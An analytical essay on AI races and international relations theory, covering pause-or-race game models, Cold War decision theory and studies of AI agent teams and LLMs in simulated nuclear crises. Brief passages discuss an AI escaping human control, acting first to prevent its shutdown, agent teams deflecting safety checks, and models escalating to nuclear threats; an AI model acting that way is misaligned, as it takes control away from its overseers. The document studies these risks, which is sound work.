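In their model, two countries each decide once whether to pause or race. Pausing makes superintelligence completely safe. Racing makes a country faster, but if that country wins, it has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

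If both countries make the same choice, the leading country wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. A country that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability.

Let *P* be a country's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* the safety level of racing (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*) / σ. If its rival pauses, the country does best to pause when *C* is at least

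*W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, *C* has to be at least

*sW* / (1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equally capable countries.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

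Between the two figures, each country would pause if it expected the other to pause and race if it expected the other to race, so the outcome depends on trust. In the first row, losing control has to be nearly nine times as bad as winning is good before a country will pause regardless of what its rival does. A government that took human extinction seriously could easily judge losing control to be that bad.

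The result changes when one country has a clear lead. With a lead of 0.2 and the first row's other values, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races. The leader still wins 62 per cent of the time, so it has little reason to take risks, while its rival has little chance of winning unless it races. Aschenbrenner also hoped that a lead would let the United States be careful. In the model it does, but in this range the lead also makes China less willing to pause.

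In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters more, racing is less worthwhile because a small gain in speed is less likely to decide the contest. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 1. One of them therefore always builds it, and the model leaves out the possibility that neither can.

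The 15 per cent risk is also a rough choice, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, the figures in the first row would become 2.9 and 5.2.

Governments' estimate of *C* is what matters in practice. As evidence that it is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a pause, and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year. More recent American policy has moved the other way. The Trump administration promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and in September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown.

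### From anarchy to hierarchy

Most of these writers treat a race as a contest that one of two countries might win. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races might lose, that it might provoke a war, and that people might lose control of AI altogether. Rivals in earlier arms races also faced the first two dangers, but the third has no real precedent.

They write that a state with a decisive advantage "could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". If the AI escaped human control, it might end up at the top of that hierarchy itself. Such a shift would be a change *of* the international system in Waltz's sense, and the result would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. Their notes cite Bostrom alongside Copeland on preventive war, Fearon on bargaining, and Deudney, who had written about superintelligence with Devanshu Singh in 2024. For the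 idea of hierarchy, they cite a 2019 chapter by Maurizio Tinnirello that applies offensive realism (the version of the theory in which states seek as much power as they can get) to AI. By 2026, citations connected the two literatures, which had developed separately.

They also use neorealism to explain how an AI might behave. States that do not seek power tend to lose influence to those that do, and the same could be true of AI systems. People and an AI could face a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. People might want to shut the AI down before it became too strong, and the AI might act first to prevent that.

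The words "unipolar" and "multipolar" become harder to apply in such a world. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies Aschenbrenner's scenario as unipolar and MAIM as multipolar. Another of its multipolar scenarios is a joint project in which the nuclear powers build one superintelligence to serve them all. Several states would share power, but a single machine might control everything that mattered, which would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

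The author also roughly estimates that the leading project has a two-thirds chance of attempting a unipolar outcome, and that such an attempt has a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe. For a multipolar attempt, the estimates are one-third and three-quarters. Together, these give about a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar future, 25 per cent of a multipolar one and 58 per cent of catastrophe. These figures are guesses, and they depend heavily on the assumption that haste and secrecy make a unipolar attempt only a third as likely as a multipolar one to avoid catastrophe.

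Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is in this race. They find that Chinese leaders, at least in public, do not talk or act as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying on this theme comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in competitive policies. However, in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of China's Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This was a company's plan rather than the government's, but an American official who expects a race will probably not draw that distinction. If the United States acts on this expectation, China may start to race in response.

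### How long could an American lead last?

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. That February, Pruet and colleagues wrote that only a few countries produced the most advanced models but that many groups were "not far behind". Comparisons of released models are an imperfect guide to the gap, because a company may have a stronger model it has not released.

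A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If China were six months behind, it would lack six months' worth of new technology at the usual pace of research, but five years' worth if AI made research ten times as fast. A gap that large might matter greatly in a conventional war, but if Fearon is right, it would not let the United States disarm China.

A lead in models is also hard to protect from theft, which could eliminate it almost immediately. Brundage reports that, according to RAND's experts, the leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable foreign governments.

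Chips are harder to steal in large numbers, and a country needs them to run a model as well as to train it. According to OpenAI's paper, the largest models of early 2026 used more than ten billion times as much computing power as those of 2010, a growth rate of about 4.6 times a year. If that rate continued in both countries, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach any given level about a year and a half later. If computing power only doubled each year, the delay would be more than three years. Better methods could shorten both delays by getting more out of each chip.

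Amodei expected a unipolar world only if China could not get millions of chips, and the United States has not consistently tried to stop China from getting them. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the controls hold, a US lead of a year or two in computing power is plausible. To stay ahead for decades, the United States would need something more, such as an abrupt jump in AI ability that let it stop China from catching up, and China would have strong reason to act before that happened.

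## Whether states, companies and AI systems act as single rational actors

Forecasts of how China would react to an American lead in AI usually treat China as one person with aims and a plan. The unitary rational actor model assumes both that an actor behaves as a single agent and that it chooses sensible means to consistent ends.

A state can act as a single actor without acting rationally. For example, a dictator with complete control of a country may start a ruinous war out of vanity. A government can also lack a consistent policy even when each minister has consistent preferences. Suppose three ministers are choosing between an air strike, a blockade and diplomacy. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the blockade, then diplomacy, then the strike, and the third prefers diplomacy, then the strike, then the blockade. A majority prefers the strike to the blockade, the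 blockade to diplomacy, and diplomacy to the strike, so if they vote on two options at a time, the policy depends on the order of the votes.

### Waltz's unitary but foolish states

Waltz assumed that states are single actors, but not that they are rational. To build his theory, he cast them "as unitary actors wanting at least to survive". He knew that real governments were more complicated, but wrote in *Theory of International Politics* that we should ask whether such an assumption is useful rather than whether it is true.

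In the same book, Waltz writes, "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." Mearsheimer quotes this sentence in *Reckless States and Realism* to correct scholars who think otherwise. At a 2008 conference in his honour, Waltz admitted he did not even like the word "rationality".

Waltz relied on competition and imitation rather than assuming that states are rational. States that do well survive and others copy them, whether or not anyone has worked out the best policy in advance. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan imitated its military staff system. Waltz took the idea from economics, where a firm that finds a cheaper process by luck will still drive its competitors out of business or force them to adopt the process.

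A rational state, as Mearsheimer defines it, can still make mistakes because it has to guess at its rivals' strength and intentions. Waltz thought many great powers had made much worse errors than wrong guesses. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, although his theory implies that other states will combine to defeat such attempts. Mearsheimer objects that the great powers largely determine what happens in international politics, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict its results. Waltz had compared his theory to a theory of markets, which can explain how competition affects firms without explaining how any one firm makes decisions.

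The comparison between firms and states is weaker than it looks, because selection depends on eliminating the actors that fail. Firms often go bankrupt, but few states disappear, as Waltz himself pointed out. A great power can survive decades of bad policy.

### Where the rational part came from

The assumption of rationality is much more prominent in deterrence theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling openly assumed that each side consciously calculates its advantages from consistent values. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, treats realism and rational deterrence theory as separate bodies of thought and finds that both leave out important aspects of the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz used both but later argued that deterrence depends on fear rather than rationality.

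Most writers on AI who assume rational actors seem to have taken the assumption from game theory, deterrence theory or decision theory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between AI teams as a game in which each team chooses its best response to the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein place their model of rival AIs among "contest success functions", formulas that give each side's chance of winning a conflict from what it puts in. For this they cite works by Fearon, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, and by two economists, none of which is neorealist.

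In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used decision theory to argue that a self-improving AI would tend to become more rational by removing inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources. An AI that would give up a small amount of resources each time to swap A for B, B for C and C for A could repeat these trades until it had nothing left. Omohundro expected the AI to correct itself, unlike Waltz's foolish states, which he expected outside pressure to punish.

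Writers on AI futures also rely more than Waltz did on the assumption that actors are rational. His theory concerns patterns that recur over centuries, so competition has time to correct foolish choices. A race to superintelligence may have only one decisive round. If the leader chooses foolishly, no later competition will replace it with a wiser leader, so a forecaster has to know how that leader will choose.

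### Three explanations of one blockade

Graham Allison made the best-known case against treating a government as one rational decision-maker. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), he described a government as a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors, and explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 in three ways.

| Model | What produces a government's action | The blockade of Cuba |
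|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | One decision-maker choosing the best means to national goals | It demonstrated resolve and left the Soviet Union time to retreat |
| Organisational process | Large organisations following their routines | The air force's plans made a small, clean air strike look impossible |
| Bureaucratic politics | Officials with different interests bargaining with one another | A group around Robert Kennedy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, won over the president |

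Allison compared the analyst's position to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the pieces. The viewer naturally assumes that one person is playing White, but the moves might come from several organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

The second model explains details that make little sense as choices. On 4 October, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the air force argued about whose pilot should fly it. When some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" strike on the missile sites, the air force offered a plan for at least 500 sorties and could not promise to destroy every missile. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but its construction crews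 laid out the sites in the same pattern as at home and left them uncamouflaged. An analyst who treats the Soviet Union as a single planner has to explain why it would let the Americans see the missiles.

Allison meant the other two models to supplement the first, not replace it, and they have problems too. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond concluded in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that all three needed substantial reformulation. The third model gives too little weight to hierarchy, since a president appoints his advisers and can overrule them. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* found that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. He hid that promise from several of the advisers whose bargaining was supposed to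 explain his policy, so the American government came fairly close to acting as one person in that decision.

### Accidents that no leader chose

Leaders can control their decisions without fully controlling their weapons. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan (1993) used formerly classified archives to uncover close calls in the American nuclear forces, several of them during the Cuban crisis. On 26 October, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile in a test scheduled before the crisis, although other missiles at the base now carried nuclear warheads. At a missile base in Montana, crews rushing to ready the first Minuteman missiles gave themselves the ability to launch without the usual outside checks. In Duluth, a guard shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and the alarm sent pilots in Wisconsin to their nuclear-armed fighters.

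None of this required a leader to be irrational, or even to make a decision. According to a summary of Sagan's later work on South Asia in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, pessimists about India and Pakistan start from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies, rather than statesmen, control the weapons. They do not think that the statesmen there are irrational.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of the rival view that good design and management can compensate for human weaknesses and make an organisation much more rational than an individual. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples. The close calls of 1962 partly fit both views, since safeguards failed repeatedly but no weapon went off.

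According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Sagan expects deterrence in South Asia to break down eventually. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, the sort of accident Sagan worries about. Pakistan did not retaliate, which is what Waltz would have predicted. But the missile carried no warhead and came at a quiet time, so the incident is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

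According to Mearsheimer, Barry Posen, another realist, suggested that states behave most like single rational actors when they are in serious danger, and that the bad habits of military organisations prevail in calmer times. This may be true of decisions that reach a president. At lower levels, the Cuban missile crisis made accidents more likely, because alerts meant that tired people were handling more weapons using improvised procedures.

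### Two games at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. A government bargains with foreign governments at one table and with its own legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home the government's "win-set". Governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

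Suppose the United States and China negotiate a limit on the computing power that either may use to train an AI model, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The American government would accept any limit from 40 to 70, and the Chinese government any limit from 60 to 90, so a limit between 60 and 70 suits both. But two-thirds of the US senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. If those 34 would reject any limit above 55, no treaty is possible, even though both governments are rational and want one.

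A narrow win-set can also be an advantage. A president who can truthfully point to a hostile Senate may get better terms, as long as some deal remains possible. Foreign pressure can widen a win-set. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy but could not get it through alone, and foreign pressure helped that faction win.

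Putnam distinguished a government that breaks its word on purpose from one that cannot get its promise carried out at home. He called the second case involuntary defection. The difference matters for an AI pause. In the game theory of Roussel and colleagues, each country either pauses or races. But a real government might sincerely agree to pause while one of its companies, or part of its own military, continued. The other side would see a violation and could not easily tell whether it was deliberate.

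### How well does the simplification predict?

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of unrealistic assumptions in 1953. An expert billiard player does not solve equations before each shot, but we can predict his shots well by supposing that he does. A defender of the unitary rational state can likewise accept everything Allison and Putnam say about governments but still ask whether their more complicated models predict any better.

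The defence works best for broad predictions in situations that leave few sensible choices. Someone in 1962 who treated the superpowers as two cautious players would have concluded that neither was likely to start a nuclear war on purpose. They would not have predicted the test launch from California or the ten-day delay in finding the missiles. Many predictions about AI rivalry are of this second kind, because they depend on whether a government will notice a breakthrough, understand it and act within weeks.

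Critics can also be too quick to blame a war on irrationality or internal quarrels. Fearon's bargaining theory, from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), mainly explains how rational leaders who consider all the losses a war would cause can still fail to find a settlement. He set aside the explanations that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses.

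Private information can lead to war without anyone behaving foolishly. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first state would win 40 per cent of the time against a strong opponent and 70 per cent against a weak one, but it does not know which it faces. After the cost of war, a strong opponent can expect 50 from fighting and a weak one 20. If the first state offers 50, either opponent will accept, and the first state keeps 50. If it offers only 20, a weak opponent will accept and the first state keeps 80, but a strong one will fight, leaving the first state with an expected 30.

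If a rational state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its opponent is weak, the low offer is worth 65 on average, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war. A strong opponent cannot prevent this just by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same.

A leader who escapes the costs of war does not fit the assumption that a state is a unitary actor, and can make war unavoidable even when both sides have complete information. Suppose both sides know that one state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that war again costs each side 10. The opponent will concede up to 70 to avoid fighting. But if the first state's leader bears none of the cost and gains an extra 15 from war because it would keep him in office, he will accept no less than 75. Formal models that represent each country by one set of payoffs can include such a leader only by treating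 his interests as the country's.

### "The project", "the state" and "the AGI"

Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage in *Superintelligence* is mostly about "projects". A project has a start date, a lead over its rivals and eventually one AI, and Bostrom asks whether it would use its power to form a singleton. He does examine whether groups of people would act together. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then shut out the other twenty-five, and a smaller clique might later shut out some of the thirty-five. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold existing rules, even if breaking them would help at first.

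Bostrom thought that an AI that was a unified agent would not have this problem. Elsewhere in the book he distinguishes the sponsors' problem of controlling a project's developers from the developers' problem of controlling the AI. His calculations about leads and takeoffs leave out both problems.

A company can stop acting as a single actor within days. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had left. In a model of competing projects, OpenAI would have been one player throughout, but for most of that week nobody could have been sure who would decide what it did next, or whether most of its researchers would soon be working for another company.

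In Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for deterrence by sabotage, the main actor is "the state". They write that dangerous AI must remain "restricted to rational actors", as nuclear deterrence also requires, and they want to keep advanced chips from rogue regimes and extremists. They therefore treat the great powers as rational and some other actors as not. They pay less attention to whether each state acts as a single actor, and parts of their argument count against this. They expect spies to recruit or extort insiders who could corrupt a rival's AI, and they warn that a single individual could cause a disaster by releasing a powerful system. A threat to bomb data centres may deter a president, but it can prevent such a release only if the president is able to restrain that individual.

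Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further and build rationality into their definition of "AGI", which covers only artificial general intelligences that are strategic and seek power. This is a legitimate way to set up the problem, but their model doesn't show how likely such systems are. They also give each AI one attack time and one defence time. If an AI consisted of thousands of copies in different data centres, these times would include the time the copies took to agree on a plan and divide up the work.

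### The American government against an American company

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

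The episode is evidence against counting AI companies as independent powers. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world, but a government department could take them off the market. Bostrom had expected governments to take over important projects, and here the United States behaved like a state that can control what happens on its territory.

It is harder to judge whether the government itself behaved as a single actor. It wanted American dominance in AI, yet for nineteen days it kept a leading American company from offering its best products. Each of Allison's models suggests a possible explanation. A single rational government might accept a short commercial loss to keep dangerous capabilities out of foreign hands. An organisational explanation would start from the tools available. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so it is likely to treat a worry about an AI model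 as a question of exports. A political explanation would depend on which officials wanted the withdrawal, who opposed them and what changed by July.

Outsiders cannot settle this without records of the decision. The Information reported in November that the government was still withholding information about the AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

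A Chinese analyst would have had the same difficulty in June, with more at stake. The order suggested voluntary cooperation, while the department's action suggested compulsion. The analyst might have concluded that the government was restraining a reckless company, that it wanted the models for itself, or that two parts of it disagreed. Deterrence by sabotage requires each country to recognise when the other is bidding for dominance, and each of these interpretations would call for a different response.

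### Are AI systems more unified than states?

An AI may fit the assumption of a single rational actor better than any government. Copies of one model start with the same training, and they have no careers, budgets or departments to protect. Bostrom discusses clans of copied minds that share the same final goals, so each member would sacrifice itself for the group. The clan would need much less of the effort that firms and armies put into making people follow orders. Allison's third model explains decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different aims, so it would explain little about such a clan.

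Copying a mind does not guarantee that the copies will act as a single actor. If the original cares above all about its own survival, each copy will care about its own survival, not the others'. Copies also see different information and receive different instructions, and those sold to different customers may work against one another.

More capable systems may not be more consistent. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked people to rank animals, humans, organisations and machines by intelligence, and asked others to rank them by how coherently they pursue their goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey was small and measured opinions rather than behaviour, but it gives some reason to doubt Omohundro's suggestion that rationality comes automatically with intelligence.

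The behaviour of AI teams is more direct evidence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why groups of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

The volunteer's dilemma, a simple model from game theory, shows how rational members can make up a careless group. Suppose that every agent gains 10 if an error is found, and that an agent who checks for it loses 1. An agent working alone will always check, but in a team each would rather another agent did it. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each checks just often enough to make the others indifferent between checking and not checking. With *n* agents, the probability that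 a given agent does not check is 0.1^(1/(*n* − 1)).

| Agents | Chance that a given agent checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |

Adding agents makes the team less safe, even though every agent is rational and wants someone to find the error. The real agents may not have calculated anything like this and may simply have reproduced how people behave in groups. The table also assumes that the agents decide independently. Copies of one model might all skip the same check for the same reason, in which case the extra agents would add even less protection.

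Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed and together doing the work of a million people. They compare controlling the copies to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. If the comparison is right, many of the difficulties that Allison and Sagan found in governments could reappear inside what would be one AI in a formal model.

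In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but teams became safer when one agent was in charge of safety or when a coordinator published a safety specification. The copies had not acted as a single agent just because they shared an origin, and part of what helped was the kind of authority that also holds governments together.

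## Other assumptions carried over from Cold War theory

Writing about AI futures shares other assumptions with Cold War theory besides the unitary rational actor. Many of its arguments assume that a stable world is a safe one, that a dominant power is on its way to ending anarchy, that the powers are similar enough to be counted as units of the same kind, that the stronger side wins, and that the Cold War is a good guide to later rivalries. Some authors defend or change these assumptions, while others use them without comment.

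### Three meanings of stability

"Stable" can mean that the distribution of power lasts, that the great powers avoid war, or that humanity is safe. Political scientists mostly meant the first two. Waltz used the word for both in 1964 but only for the first in 1979. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful, which are separate claims. Monteiro points out that those who expected unipolarity to end soon showed little or no interest in whether it was peaceful.

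| Arrangement | Does it last? | Do great powers avoid war? | Is humanity safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar Europe before 1945 | About three centuries | No | From extinction by war, yes, because nobody had the weapons |
| Cold War bipolarity | About 45 years | The two superpowers fought no declared war | No, because a nuclear war was possible |
| A bad singleton | Perhaps for ever | Yes, because it has no rivals | No |

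If two arrangements carry the same yearly risk of catastrophic war, the one that lasts longer is more dangerous, unless something worse replaces the shorter-lived one. Suppose each carries a 0.1 per cent risk of war every year, but one has a 5 per cent chance each year of ending peacefully and the other only a 0.5 per cent chance. War comes before a peaceful end about 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 17 per cent in the second.

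*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) shifts between these meanings in one argument. It proposes mechanisms in AI chips that would help countries assure one another about their AI projects. It warns that AI could cause international instability by upsetting existing balances of power and undermining nuclear deterrence. It suggests that, to "stabilize the situation", states would want assurances against both.

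Preserving the distribution of power and keeping the peace are each possible without the other, but Cold War theory treats them as parts of one problem. The Soviet collapse was the largest shift in the balance of power since 1945, and the superpowers did not fight over it. The Cuban missile crisis happened while both superpowers were firmly in place. And if two countries lost control of equally powerful AI systems, the balance between them would not protect anyone.

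The paper partly corrects the problem by distinguishing two kinds of guarantee. One would prevent AI from significantly changing the balance of power among major states. The other would protect each state's sovereignty, and especially its nuclear deterrent, even if the balance shifted. Under the second, the United States could double its economy with AI as long as enough Chinese missiles could still survive an attack. This is close to what Schelling meant by a stable balance, and a country that expects to pull ahead would find it easier to accept than the first guarantee.

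Bostrom distinguished the meanings more clearly. In his 2005 note, he accepted that a singleton might last forever but warned that it might be a bad one. Anyone who argues that a singleton would end arms races, and so be stable, and so be safe, leaves out that warning.

### From one superpower to no rivals

Unipolarity in the 1990s left anarchy in place because, as Waltz (2000) observed, states still had to provide for their own security.

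Writers on AI often expect a dominant power to keep gaining power until it has no rivals. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result of many scenarios in which one actor gains a decisive technological lead, because that actor could use its lead to stop others from catching up. But a state with a large lead may not try to stop them. The United States was far ahead around 2000, yet it traded heavily with China while China caught up.

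A lead produces a singleton by this route only if the leader can overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and decides to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 50 per cent chance of getting far ahead, a 30 per cent chance of then being able to overcome those weapons, and a 50 per cent chance of choosing to do so if it could. The chance of a unipolar world is 50 per cent, but the chance of a singleton is only 7.5 per cent. Treating the two outcomes as the same amounts to assuming that the last two chances are 100 per cent.

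Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that unipolarity (a world with one superpower) can last in a nuclear world, and that whether it does depends on the strategy the superpower chooses.

Hendrycks and colleagues revised the assumption by distinguishing "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Under subnuclear dominance, a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence still works, much as it did for the United States after 1991. Under a strategic monopoly, the leader has complete control and its rivals are at its mercy, and only this would be a singleton.

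The distinction matters because a rival might live with the first, as China has lived with American superiority, but go to war to prevent the second. The rival has to decide whether to fight before it knows which one a project will produce. For example, an AI that begins by improving a country's factories might later find a way to track submarines.

### Counting powers of different kinds

Waltz called states "like units" because they all make laws, raise taxes and defend their territory, and differ mainly in how well they can do these things. That made it reasonable to rank states by their capabilities and count the strongest.

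Writers on AI who describe multipolar futures still count powers, as Cold War theorists did, but no longer require those powers to be alike. States, companies and AI systems differ in ways that matter in a conflict.

| | State | AI company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Its own | Offices and data centres in countries that states govern | None; it runs on computers that others own, unless it takes control of them |
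| Law | Makes and enforces it | Has to obey it | Legally someone's property |
| Force | Police and armed forces | Guards and computer security | Whatever it can hack or persuade people to use |

The American government could make Anthropic withdraw its best models, but great powers have no government above them that could force them to do something similar. Territory also still matters to AI, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead to a war between the United States and China.

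The number of powers also depends on what we count. Suppose two countries each have three leading AI companies, and each company runs 10,000 copies of its best model. This world has two powers if we count states, six if we count companies and 60,000 if we count copies. Deutsch and Singer's formula gives one pair of states, 15 pairs of companies or about 1.8 billion pairs of copies. If each government can shut down its own companies, and the copies do what the companies want, a strategist should count states. If the copies can act on their own, counting only states may miss the most important conflicts.

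Which actors to count may also depend on the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have made their country a great power, but a single careless one could cause an accident. If each of the 72 had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 7 per cent, even in a world with only two great powers.

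Capabilities are also harder to measure than they were in the Cold War. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Two governments could then both expect to win a war. Waltz thought two superpowers could judge each other's strength fairly well, but this advantage of bipolarity may not carry over to AI.

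Most formal models of AI rivalry avoid these problems by assuming a fixed number of similar players. This is reasonable for studying a race between two laboratories, but it is misleading to apply the results to a contest between a government, a company and a machine.

### Does the stronger side win?

Cold War theorists disagreed about how much superior strength mattered. Neorealists explained international politics largely by the distribution of capabilities, but Waltz thought the American failure in Vietnam illustrated the limits of military force. Schelling argued that in a nuclear crisis, the side more willing to take risks could prevail against a stronger opponent.

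Writers on AI who expect a decisive advantage give capability a larger role. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Epidemics and local allies also helped the Spaniards, so the conquest is not a clear case of better technology winning by itself.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how AI models behave when one side has more nuclear weapons. Payne had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two invented countries in a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

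The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each turn went as follows:

1. Both models assessed the situation and their opponent's credibility.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.
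4. The game revealed both actions at the same time and adjusted the two sides' territory and forces.

The models could choose from thirty actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would turn it into a more extreme one. Only the model that chose the action knew that the change was accidental.

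Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table shows wins and losses against other models.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Payne reports that GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games despite its nuclear superiority (57 per cent of the two sides' nuclear power). It usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents could escalate without much fear of a response. When a deadline made defeat certain, it became far more aggressive and won most of its games. Payne concludes that capability brings no strategic benefit unless others believe its owner will use it.

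The result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 does not seem to have had the larger arsenal in every open-ended game. In one of them, Claude's assessment calls GPT-5.2 "State B", the side with fewer warheads. Four games is also a small sample, since a player with an even chance in each would lose all four about 6 per cent of the time.

The game's rules matter more because they rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game, so a model that held back would tend to lose regardless of its arsenal. The game treated nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a model could launch an all-out attack and win without facing the retaliation that deterrence depends on. GPT-5.2's restraint was a losing strategy under these rules, but a real government might have had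 good reason to choose it.

We also cannot be sure that the deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In some of the scenarios with deadlines, the models were also told that their country faced an imminent nuclear attack or that defeat would destroy their government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

A comparison within one scenario is more convincing. In a crisis that tested each side's alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening each other's cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The countries had the same forces in both games, so the difference came from the players or from chance. This counts against forecasting a crisis from the two sides' arsenals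 alone, though it doesn't refute Waltz, who did not claim to predict individual decisions.

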